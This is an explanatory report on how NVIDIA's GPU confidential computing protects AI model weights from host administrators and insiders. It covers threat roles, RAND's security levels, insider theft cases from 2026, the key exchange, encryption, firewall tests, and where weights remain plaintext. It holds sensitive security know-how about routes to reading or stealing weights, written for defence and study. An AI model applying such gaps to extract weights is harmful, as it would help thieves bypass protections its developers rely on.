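# GPU confidential computing and its limits against insiders with administrative credentials

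## What GPU confidential computing protects, and from which administrators

GPU confidential computing is a set of hardware features that prevent a server's operators from reading the memory of a program running on it. Makers of ordinary processors (CPUs) developed the technique first, for customers who wanted to use cloud computers without trusting the cloud company. NVIDIA later extended it to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models, starting with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. An AI developer can use it to serve a model from a machine whose administrators should be unable to copy the model. But a server has several kinds of administrator, and the hardware blocks only some of them from reading the model.

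### Weights and where they sit

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models under confidential computing.

Whoever copies the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on protecting weights because they are the product of nearly everything that is expensive about building a model: the data, the computing power and the improvements to the training method. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about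 three quarters of a word). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a talk on data centres and model weights, that a thief can also remove the safety training.

To load a model, a server reads the weights from disk, where they are usually encrypted, into CPU memory. It then sends them across the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU to the GPU, into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the GPU chip. The weights stay in HBM for as long as the model runs.

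Disk encryption protects a model if a drive is stolen, and network encryption protects it if a cable is tapped, but neither helps once the model is running, because the GPU has to compute on the unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's system by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, states that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory at runtime. The decryption key therefore has to reach the machine, and whoever controls an ordinary machine can read what the key unlocks.

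Official descriptions can be unclear about where data is encrypted. A 2026 draft report by NIST, the US standards institute, says confidential computing encrypts data while a computer processes it in memory. This is true of the CPU's memory chips, which contain only ciphertext, but the processor itself works on decrypted data. The model's weights are therefore always readable somewhere inside the protected boundary, and confidential computing protects them by controlling who has access inside it.

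Confidential computing also protects only the copy of the weights on the protected server. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some labs still kept copies on researchers' laptops, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a careless backup can defeat this protection.

### What a host administrator can do on an ordinary server

A host administrator is anyone with full control of the physical server's operating system, hypervisor or management controller, including through a stolen account. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines and assigns each its memory. On an ordinary server, it can also read that memory, or pause a virtual machine and save its memory to a file.

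A CPU addresses a GPU through windows called base address registers, which make parts of the GPU appear as ordinary memory. Gu and colleagues write that, with confidential mode off, administrators on the host can use these windows to freely read and change the GPU's control registers and device memory, including data that a customer has put there from inside a virtual machine. This is how the machine normally works, so it requires no software flaw or special skill. Confidential mode exists largely to block this access.

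Administrators can also get in through the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard that lets staff restart the server or replace its firmware remotely. Gu and colleagues say confidential mode has to withstand an attacker who can use this controller, replace the GPU's firmware, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another and pull it out of its slot.

Someone who can read the weights must still copy them out to steal them. A frontier model takes up terabytes, which RAND regards as helpful to defenders because they can watch for large transfers or limit the rate at which data leaves. The limit has to be stricter than the file size suggests, because a copy that keeps only 4 bits of each weight still performs decently, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous.

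### The protected environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the properties that matter for AI: not even the operating system's kernel can read the TEE's memory; debugging tools, which would otherwise let an outsider watch or alter the program, do not work inside it; and the TEE can produce signed proof of the code it is running.

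A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a trusted execution environment that covers a whole virtual machine. AMD's version of the necessary CPU feature is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. The CPU encrypts each CVM's memory with a separate key that the host never receives. NVIDIA's GPU protection requires a CVM because the weights pass through the CVM on their way to the GPU and the CVM configures the GPU. The drawback is that the protected area contains a whole operating system and all its services, whereas a smaller environment would contain only the program that runs the model.

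The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" means that the user must rely on it. The TCB includes the CPU, the GPU, their makers' firmware and everything in the CVM, but not the host's operating system or hypervisor. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the CVM also undermines the protection of the GPU.

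Attestation is signed evidence from a chip about its identity, firmware and settings. In a CVM, it can also cover the software that the machine started. The evidence contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of each component, and a verifier compares them with approved values. The owner of the weights can then require a match before handing over the decryption key, a step called key release. Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is harmless. If the approved system includes a remote login for an administrator, the check passes and the administrator can still log in.

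### The administrators

GPU confidential computing always requires trusting someone. Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, summed up the technique's promise as cloud AI in which no party needs to trust another. But its white paper with Anthropic notes that if one party alone builds the software that runs in the protected environment, the others cannot be sure that the builder has not added a way to reveal the weights or the users' data.

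| Administrator | What this role controls | Position when confidential mode is on |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Starting, pausing and stopping virtual machines; assigning GPUs to them | Outside. This is the role that the hardware mainly excludes |
| Management controller | Power, firmware updates and remote control of the physical server | Outside |
| Cluster | The software that distributes work over many servers | Outside if it only starts and stops CVMs; inside if it can start programs within them |
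| Guest | Root access inside the CVM | Inside |
| Image builder and signer | The software that the CVM starts, and the signature that marks it as approved | Inside in effect, since this code handles the decrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | The approved measurements and the rules for handing over the key | Outside the server, but able to send the key elsewhere |
| Data-centre technician | Physical access to the server, its cables, memory modules and GPUs | Partly excluded. Encryption covers some connections, but opening up the chips is beyond what the makers promise to resist |

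The term "host administrator" covers the first two rows. In a small company, one person may hold most of the roles, including roles on both sides of the hardware boundary, in which case the boundary excludes nobody. Confidential computing also does not guarantee availability, so even an excluded host administrator can still switch the server off.

Each row describes a set of powers, regardless of who holds them. A thief with an administrator's password has the same access to a server as the administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore assume an attacker who controls everything outside the protected environment, and they treat a break-in and a disloyal employee as two routes to that control. RAND likewise expects measures against insiders to work against outsiders who pose as them. However, an employee may have a badge and know what colleagues would find odd, while an intruder may hold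 several accounts at once, which defeats a rule that two people must approve a change. RAND's stricter levels therefore require at least 24 hours before a change to the code around the weights takes effect, so that nobody can use a few hijacked laptops to propose and approve it overnight.

### Insider cases in 2026

Two criminal cases in 2026 gave concrete examples of insider risk at AI companies, but there is no public sign that model weights left the company in either case.

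On September 30 OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 and charged him with trying to intercept oral communications. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as having "no indications" that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement covers what OpenAI had found by mid-October and does not establish that nothing was taken. Prosecutors have alleged no motive or foreign direction, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026), although the Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted the investigation. As of October 14 no plea had been reported, and the law presumes the engineer innocent.

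In the other case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) describes the stolen material as more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but does not mention model weights. Prosecutors said that Ding had abused privileged access.

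Confidential computing would probably have stopped neither man. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that secrets of this type are harder to guard than weights because know-how is spread over documents, code, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Weights are a file, which a company can lock up. The two cases are therefore good evidence that people inside AI companies will take risks to get at secrets, but they are little help in estimating how often anyone tries to steal weights.

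### Someone else's servers, or one's own

Whose staff the hardware excludes depends on who runs the host. When a developer rents servers from a cloud company, the host administrators and technicians work for the cloud company, and the guest administrators, image builders and signers work for the developer. Confidential computing lets the developer use the machines without letting the cloud company's staff read the weights. When a developer instead installs its model in a customer's own data centre, a use that Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe, the excluded host administrator is the customer's IT department.

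This works only if the developer keeps the other roles. If the developer lets the cloud company run the service that holds the decryption key, the company regains much of the access that the hardware had blocked.

When a developer runs its own servers, everyone in the table may work for the same employer. The hardware stops the staff who maintain thousands of machines from reading what runs on them, but it does not stop the staff who build the software and approve key release. This shortens the list of people who could take the weights, though experts disagree about how much that helps. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and suggest that a developer may want to keep the weights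 out of its own direct reach from the start of training.

Buyers of confidential computing mostly hear about the case where one company rents GPUs from another. That case is easier because the two companies have separate staff, separate accounts and a contract between them. Inside one company, the separation exists only if somebody creates it, and a team that has root access to the hosts and can sign images controls both the machines and the software that runs on them.

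### RAND's security levels

Much of the discussion about protecting model weights uses the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND defined in a 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and matched each level to a class of attacker. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, and an SL2 system can probably stop professionals who make opportunistic attempts. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds insiders and criminal syndicates, SL4 adds the ordinary operations of leading state-backed groups, and SL5 adds the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

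RAND first recommends confidential computing at SL4, one level above SL3, which deals with insiders. At SL3, it recommends reducing the number of people with access, using interfaces that return the model's answers but never its weights, and requiring at least two people to approve sensitive code changes. Software enforces most of these rules. Attackers at SL4 are likely to know of flaws in that software that its makers have not yet found, and can use them to become administrators. RAND therefore moves the most critical protections into hardware. A company that buys confidential GPUs but skips the SL3 measures is following RAND's advice in the wrong order.

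The experts disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 should contain. Confidential computing was one of only two points on which RAND reports overwhelming agreement, even though the GPU version was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND requires the protected environment to resist physical attack, which GPU products of the time did not do. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the environment and never leave it. The environment may run only signed code that has been audited and fixed in advance, and that code may output only the model's responses. At SL5, RAND allows two storage designs. Either the weights themselves, and not only their key, exist solely inside the protected environment, or the weights are stored on a network with no outside connection.

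In her 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were then finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She helps lead the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that aims to let US labs "activate SL5 within 3-6 months of choosing to do so" (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The group published a first draft standard in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion, and they list insiders as one way it could gain access. They mainly have in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, so the developer's own servers are the most important case.

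The draft includes confidential computing among its measures, which it does not rank. It requires accelerators, a class of chips that includes GPUs, to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial products do not fully meet this requirement. The chips sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no outside connection, and physical limits on bandwidth are meant to keep the weights inside if every other measure fails.

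In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. The respondents ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, better sharing of information about incidents, and permission rules for AI agents. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was in the top six on a separate list ranked by cost-effectiveness, so the respondents seem to have regarded hardware protection as important but expensive.

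These endorsements are less independent than they look, because Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Irregular worked on both the 2024 report and the 2026 agenda, and Irregular also co-wrote the white paper with Anthropic. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells security services to AI labs. However, they took the order of the priorities from the people they consulted, and they do not name confidential computing among the recommendations that are good for Irregular's business.

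## How weights reach the GPU without the host administrator reading them

A model's weights start in an encrypted file and cross disks, memory and a bus that the host administrator controls before reaching the GPU's memory. Under confidential computing, they stay encrypted along this path and exist as plaintext only inside the CVM and the GPU. The CPU keeps the host administrator out of the CVM, and the GPU has separate defences.

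### The route of one tensor

A model file is a collection of tensors, which are arrays of weights. One tensor might be an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, which takes up 134 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

The server reads the encrypted weights from a disk or network that the host administrator can also read. Once the server has passed attestation, a remote key service sends the decryption key into the confidential virtual machine (CVM). NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a program inside the CVM receives the key and passes it to the model-serving software, which decrypts the weights there.

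Devices such as GPUs normally copy data straight from a computer's memory, a method called direct memory access (DMA), but the CPU blocks them from the CVM's private memory, which holds the tensor. NVIDIA's driver inside the CVM therefore encrypts the tensor again, with a key it shares with the GPU, and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which is memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all read. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe bus, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the compute protected region (CPR). The CPR is the part of GPU memory that confidential mode closes to the host.

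| Stage | Form of the weights | Who holds the key | What the host administrator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk or network | Encrypted file | The key service and, after attestation, the CVM | Ciphertext and the size of the file |
| Private memory of the CVM | Plaintext inside the CPU, ciphertext in the memory chips | The CPU's security processor and memory controller | Ciphertext at most |
| Bounce buffer | Ciphertext under a session key | The driver in the CVM, and the GPU | Ciphertext, and the size and timing of transfers |
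| PCIe bus | The same ciphertext | The driver in the CVM, and the GPU | The same, with a bus analyser |
| CPR in the GPU's HBM | Plaintext | Nobody, because there is no encryption | Nothing, as long as the GPU's firewall holds |

The CPU's memory encryption does not cover the bounce buffer, because a device has no access to the CVM's memory key. While the tensor is in the buffer, only encryption with the session key protects it.

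The second encryption takes time because the CPU does it in software. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, a company that runs all its models in confidential mode, measured transfers to a B300, a GPU of the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. Transfers from "pinned" memory, which the operating system keeps in one place, are usually faster, but confidential mode slowed them from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. Transfers from ordinary "pageable" memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15, making them the faster of the two. At those speeds the example tensor takes 9 to 34 milliseconds to load instead of about 2. The delay matters little for a server that runs for days, because the GPU loads each weight only once, at start-up.

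### How the CPU shields the virtual machine

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the CPU's part on AMD chips. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the CPU, generates a random encryption key for each CVM, so even CVMs that start from identical software get different keys. It loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit between the CPU and its memory chips, over a connection that the hypervisor cannot reach. The controller then encrypts everything the CVM writes to memory and decrypts everything it reads back. When the hypervisor interrupts the CVM, the CPU saves the CVM's registers in encrypted form before handing over control, so the hypervisor cannot read any key or weights they contain.

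The encryption also depends on the data's physical address, so the same block of weights has different ciphertext at different addresses, and ciphertext that an administrator copies to another address decrypts to nonsense. But if the CVM writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is identical, and researchers have used such patterns to infer what a virtual machine was doing. Newer AMD chips can prevent the host from reading the ciphertext.

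Encryption alone does not stop the host from changing which memory the CVM uses. A virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, which the hypervisor maps to physical pages. The hypervisor could restore an old copy of a page or map two of the CVM's addresses to the same page. This does not expose the plaintext to the hypervisor, but it can cause the program that holds the keys to read stale or wrong data.

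SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table. For every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, the table records which virtual machine owns the page, its address within that machine, and whether the machine has accepted it. Suppose the CVM has stored a secret at address A, and the hypervisor then places a different page there. The hypervisor has to register the new page in the table, and the hardware always marks a newly registered page as not yet accepted. When the CVM next reads address A, the CPU raises an error instead of returning data. Because the CVM already accepted a page at A, the error can only mean that the hypervisor has swapped the page, and Asad and colleagues say the CVM should then shut down. The protection depends on the CVM's operating system, because if it accepted the new page, the hypervisor could keep switching between the two.

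NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the older feature SEV as the requirement for AMD CPUs and SEV-SNP only as a recommendation, although it assumes SEV-SNP elsewhere. Keeping out a host administrator requires SEV-SNP, because without it the host can tamper with the memory of the driver that holds the GPU's session keys.

The CPU checks the same table when a device tries to access memory. Without this check, an administrator could instruct a network card or disk controller to read or overwrite the CVM's private pages. The check also applies to the GPU, so the weights need a bounce buffer. A newer standard called TDISP lets the CVM give an approved GPU direct access to its private memory.

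According to Asad and colleagues, Intel's TDX offers the same kind of isolation as SEV-SNP and differs mostly in names and firmware details.

### The GPU's security engines and secure boot

Several specialised processors on the GPU share the security work. NVIDIA has published little about them beyond diagrams and patents, so the most detailed account comes from Gu and colleagues. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted the calls that the closed-source software made, and compared the results with the patents. Their test server had H100 GPUs and AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP.

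| Engine | Work in confidential mode | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the firmware of the GSP | None |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Negotiates keys, manages the GPU's resources and carries out the driver's commands | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Creates the CPR, switches on confidential mode, signs attestation reports and wipes memory | 6 |
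| Copy engines | Move data, encrypting what leaves the CPR and decrypting what enters it | 32 |

The host administrator can replace the GPU's firmware, so the GPU has to check it at every start, a process called secure boot. On some servers, a separate security chip on the board checks the FSP's firmware before anything else runs. The FSP also checks this firmware, using code that NVIDIA built permanently into the GPU. The GSP starts next, then SEC2.

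The GSP's firmware comes in the same package as the driver, which places two firmware images in unprotected memory where the GPU can fetch them. The driver then sends the FSP the smaller image's address, hash and signature. The FSP copies that image into the GPU, verifies NVIDIA's signature and starts it. The smaller image then copies and verifies the larger one, which runs the GSP from then on.

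An administrator can alter either image while it waits in memory, but the signature will no longer match and the GPU will not run it. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that once the firmware is loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. Secure boot therefore shows that NVIDIA wrote the firmware, but the owner of the weights still has to check through attestation that the version is current and free of known flaws.

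### The key exchange and the 44 session keys

The driver and the GPU need a shared secret, but every message between them passes through the host. They establish the secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity and set up encrypted communication. The driver in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) opens the session, and the GPU System Processor (GSP) responds.

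SPDM uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its textbook form, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. The host administrator can copy both messages, but there is no known way to compute the shared value from them in a feasible time on ordinary computers.

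The exchange alone doesn't prove who is at the other end. An administrator who controls the connection could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypt everything sent between them. To prevent this, the driver must confirm that the messages it receives come from a genuine GPU, which holds a private key from the factory. NVIDIA says that on Blackwell this key is fused into the chip and never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

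From the shared secret the driver and the GPU derive 44 separate keys, which Gu and colleagues found in the open part of the driver:

- The GSP has six. Two protect commands and replies, one for each direction, and two protect memory transfers in the same way. The last two protect reports of memory errors, of which there are two types.
- SEC2 also has six. Ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel each have one key for encrypting data and one for signing commands. Another two serve the channel that wipes memory.
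- The copy engines have 32. An H100 has eight of these engines as far as software is concerned, and each has a key for each direction, both for ordinary programs and for the kernel, which makes 8 × 2 × 2.

SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, so all of its keys protect traffic to the GPU. Weights are most likely encrypted with a copy engine's key for CPU-to-GPU transfers by ordinary programs.

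Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the keys are stored where the hypervisor cannot reach them, and that the hardware destroys them when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets. The keys are less secret inside the CVM. Gu and colleagues replaced a standard encryption library in their own CVM with a modified copy to read the keys that NVIDIA's software was using. This is not a flaw in the GPU, since they controlled the CVM. A guest administrator could get the keys that protect the weights on the bus in the same way, but would gain little from them because that administrator can already read the weights in the CVM's memory.

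### How encryption detects changed and repeated messages

The GPU and the driver encrypt their traffic with AES-GCM, a widely used method that keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect any change to it. The encryption uses a 256-bit key and, for each message, a new 96-bit number called the initialisation vector (IV).

AES-GCM splits a message into blocks. To encrypt block number i, it runs the AES cipher on the IV and i together, which produces a string of bits that looks random, and combines this string with the plaintext:

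C = P ⊕ E(K, IV, i)

Here P is the plaintext block, C is the ciphertext, K is the key, and ⊕ flips each bit of P where the other string has a 1. The receiver generates the same string and applies it again to restore P.

The IV must never repeat under the same key. If two messages share an IV, they are encrypted with the same random-looking string, which cancels out when an eavesdropper XORs the two ciphertexts: C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can then read the other.

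With encryption alone, an administrator could still flip bits in data they cannot read. AES-GCM therefore also computes an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the ciphertext, the key and the IV. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. Without the key, an attacker could only guess a valid tag for altered ciphertext, and a guess is extremely unlikely to be right.

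The counter lets the GPU reject a recorded message that an administrator sends again later, even though its tag was valid the first time. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both ends keep their own count of messages and use it to set the IV, and that the receiver ignores any IV sent with the message. If an administrator records message 57 and resends it when the GPU expects message 58, the GPU computes the tag with the IV for 58, gets a different result and rejects the message. Omitting or reordering messages fails for the same reason. The administrator can stop the weights from loading, but cannot make the GPU load an older or rearranged set without an error.

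This holds for the contents of encrypted messages, but a host administrator can read or change some of the control data that accompanies them.

The counter can also run out. NVIDIA (2025) warns in release notes for its confidential-computing software that transfers fail once a copy engine has used up its IVs. Only part of the IV can be a counter, because counting through all 2⁹⁶ values would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages per second. Key sharing also suggests this, since several channels on one copy engine use the same key but keep separate counts, and they would repeat each other's IVs unless another part of the IV told them apart.

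The remedy is to replace the key periodically, which NVIDIA's software can do automatically. As of August 2025, it could not do this on Blackwell or on Hopper servers that give eight GPUs to one CVM. NVIDIA told users of those Hopper servers to restart the CVM to get new keys, and noted that someone with superuser access could collect ciphertext to try to break the old keys. NVIDIA did not indicate that anyone had succeeded.

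### The PCIe firewall and the register scan

Encrypting the traffic would not protect the weights if the host administrator could still read the GPU's memory through the address windows described earlier. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU's PCIe connection blocks access to the CPR through these windows. It also hides most of the control registers, the small storage locations through which software sets up and monitors the GPU. NVIDIA calls the part that hides them the BAR0 decoupler, after the window (BAR0) where the registers appear. A few registers stay visible so the host can still manage the card.

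NVIDIA does not publish a list of the visible registers, so Gu and colleagues counted them. Acting as a hostile administrator, they wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte window of an H100 four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with confidential mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
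| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Most reads that had produced an error now also returned zero. This helps the defender, because an administrator cannot tell from a zero whether the firewall is hiding a register or no register exists at that address.

The scan is good evidence that the firewall works as NVIDIA describes for reads, but it did not test whether the host can write to registers that return zero. Some of the 1,042 fields may hold nothing more sensitive than a version number, but Gu and colleagues could not tell because NVIDIA keeps the meaning of most registers secret. They asked the company to explain the fields. They did identify one value that a host administrator can still watch, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU logs a memory error, but they judged the risk low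 because such errors are rare.

Once a computing engine on the GPU has used memory in the compute protected region (CPR), the hardware stops it from reaching any memory outside. A faulty or malicious program on the GPU therefore cannot copy the weights into an unprotected area where the host could read them. The copy engines can move data out of the CPR, but they encrypt it. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, an NVIDIA talk by Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers (2023), describes a second firewall that blocks access from other GPUs over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

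### The management controller and debug ports

The management controller reaches the GPU over wires separate from PCIe. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that "the effects can be catastrophic" if the wrong person gains access to it. In confidential mode, the GPU closes every management path that could reach a customer's data, and the remaining paths return only anonymous information about the card's health. Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers show the controller's connection ending at the FSP, which allows a few actions such as a reset.

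The GPU also disables JTAG, a standard electrical interface that engineers use to test chips and inspect their internal state. Otherwise, a technician could connect a probe to it and bypass the drivers.

Performance counters record events such as memory accesses. Confidential mode turns them off because an observer can use them to infer what a program is doing. Developers need the counters to find out why a program is slow, so NVIDIA also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on.

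A host administrator could try to start the GPU in this development mode without telling the customer. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" flag, normally after a successful attestation. Attestation fails in development mode, but a customer who skips it gets a working GPU and no warning because, according to NVIDIA, the flag is already set.

The administrator can also switch confidential mode off. The setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect only at the next reset. Gu and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's patents that SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory during a reset, before anything on the bus can read it, which would leave the administrator with a GPU that no longer holds the weights.

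There is less independent evidence for these defences than for the PCIe firewall. The register scan used PCIe and did not test the management controller's connection or JTAG, so NVIDIA's own statements are the only evidence for both lockouts.

### Weights in HBM are plaintext

On Hopper, the weights sit unencrypted in HBM, where only access control protects them. NVIDIA relies on the HBM being inside the GPU package, out of reach of common tools such as interposers, which are placed between a chip and its memory to record the signals. An attacker would have to open the package to reach the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues say would very likely destroy the chip.

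According to Verma and Drean, confidential mode encrypts the CPU's memory, the PCIe link and, from Blackwell onwards, NVLink. Data in HBM and the GPU's computing cores is unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, so once the data has arrived, computation on the GPU is almost as fast as usual.

Some marketing and technical texts give a different impression. In March 2026, NVIDIA described "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on Hopper and Blackwell and said memory encryption keeps model weights from the host. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* says the technique works by "encrypting application code, models, and data in use". The security company Fortanix, an NVIDIA partner, makes the strongest claim, writing in *Bringing Confidential Computing to AI Factories* that the weights "remain encrypted in memory even during computation" on CPUs and GPUs.

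These statements are correct for the CPU's memory chips. Applied to HBM on a Hopper GPU, they are wrong.

The evidence for Blackwell is less direct, but it suggests that the large data-centre GPUs also leave their memory unencrypted. NVIDIA states in its August 2025 release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory. That card uses separate memory chips outside the GPU package, where an attacker could attach a probe. The entries for the B200 and for Hopper, both of which use HBM, contain no such statement. In mid-2026 NVIDIA listed NVLink encryption among the protections of the B200 and B300, but again made no claim about HBM. Together with Verma and Drean's account, this makes it very likely that weights on the B200 and B300, which run the largest models, are plaintext in HBM.

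Public descriptions of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, do not make clear whether data in its HBM is encrypted. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean either encryption or access control. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026), a news article, reports that the rack "encrypts every bus". Taken literally, this would include the connection between a GPU and its HBM, but the article then discusses the links that join CPUs and GPUs. Even if the connection to HBM is encrypted, the data may not stay encrypted once it is in memory. Buyers who need encrypted HBM should ask NVIDIA for a written statement about the exact model.

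Because the weights sit in HBM as plaintext, a host administrator who found a gap in the firewall could read them. If they were encrypted there, the administrator would also need the key. Encryption in HBM would not stop a guest administrator, because the GPU would decrypt the weights for any program in the CVM that has permission to use them.

### From Graviton to Hopper

Researchers proposed protected GPUs several years before anyone could buy one. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the driver. Its designers could not alter a real NVIDIA GPU, so they tested it by emulation. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between CPU and GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, it did not protect against an attacker with hardware access to the PCIe bus or the GPU's memory. Two systems from 2023 avoided new hardware. SAGE used a protected program on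 the CPU to verify the GPU, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs before they ran.

NVIDIA could change its own chips and build on a protected region of memory that its GPUs already used to play copyrighted video without letting other software copy the frames. If a part of the GPU reads from this region and then tries to write elsewhere, it causes an error. The compute protected region (CPR) applies the same rule to computation.

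NVIDIA first tried confidential computing on its Ampere generation, using new firmware that could keep data secret but could not hide the program or detect changes to either. Hopper added the missing hardware, including the firewall for registers and encryption in the copy engines. NVIDIA opened the feature to early users in July 2023.

Unlike Graviton, today's GPU confidential computing is available on real hardware and runs existing programs without requiring customers to rewrite them, but its trusted boundary contains a larger and older body of software. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA had to adapt each existing route between CPU and GPU separately, and that the routes differ in how completely they protect the data they carry.

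### Parts that outsiders know only by inference

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, its attestation tools, and the driver that manages memory shared between CPU and GPU. The GPU's firmware remains closed, as does most of CUDA, the software that programs use to run work on NVIDIA's GPUs.

Even the division of work between the engines is uncertain. In its 2023 talk, NVIDIA said that the FSP sets up confidential mode and handles attestation, but its patents assign both tasks to SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved these tasks from one engine to the other as the design developed. They point out that the choice doesn't affect security against the host, because both engines are inside the trusted boundary. It would matter to an auditor, who needs to know which firmware to examine. Nobody outside NVIDIA can see how the GSP hands over to SEC2 during start-up,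 and driver code suggests that the arrangement changes again on Blackwell.

The largest gap concerns the weights themselves, which reach the GPU through CUDA. Gu and colleagues could observe CUDA only from outside. They saw it request the session keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call encryption functions. From this they inferred how a large block of data moves through the bounce buffer, an account they call "reasoned speculation". Of the six data paths in their table of results, CUDA is the only one for which they mark both secrecy and integrity as unknown.

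The inference is strong because NVIDIA's description matches it, the firewall blocks the direct route, and the slower transfers that Verma and Drean measured are what software encryption would produce. Anyone who controls a host can also test part of it by loading a public model in a CVM and searching the bounce buffers from the host for the model's known weights. Finding them would disprove NVIDIA's account, but failing to find them would show only that they did not appear during that test.

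## Choosing a hardware mode and what it costs

NVIDIA's confidential modes differ in how many GPUs one CVM can use and whether the hardware encrypts the links between those GPUs. The choice depends mainly on the size of the model, because only models too large for one GPU use these links, and they use them constantly.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

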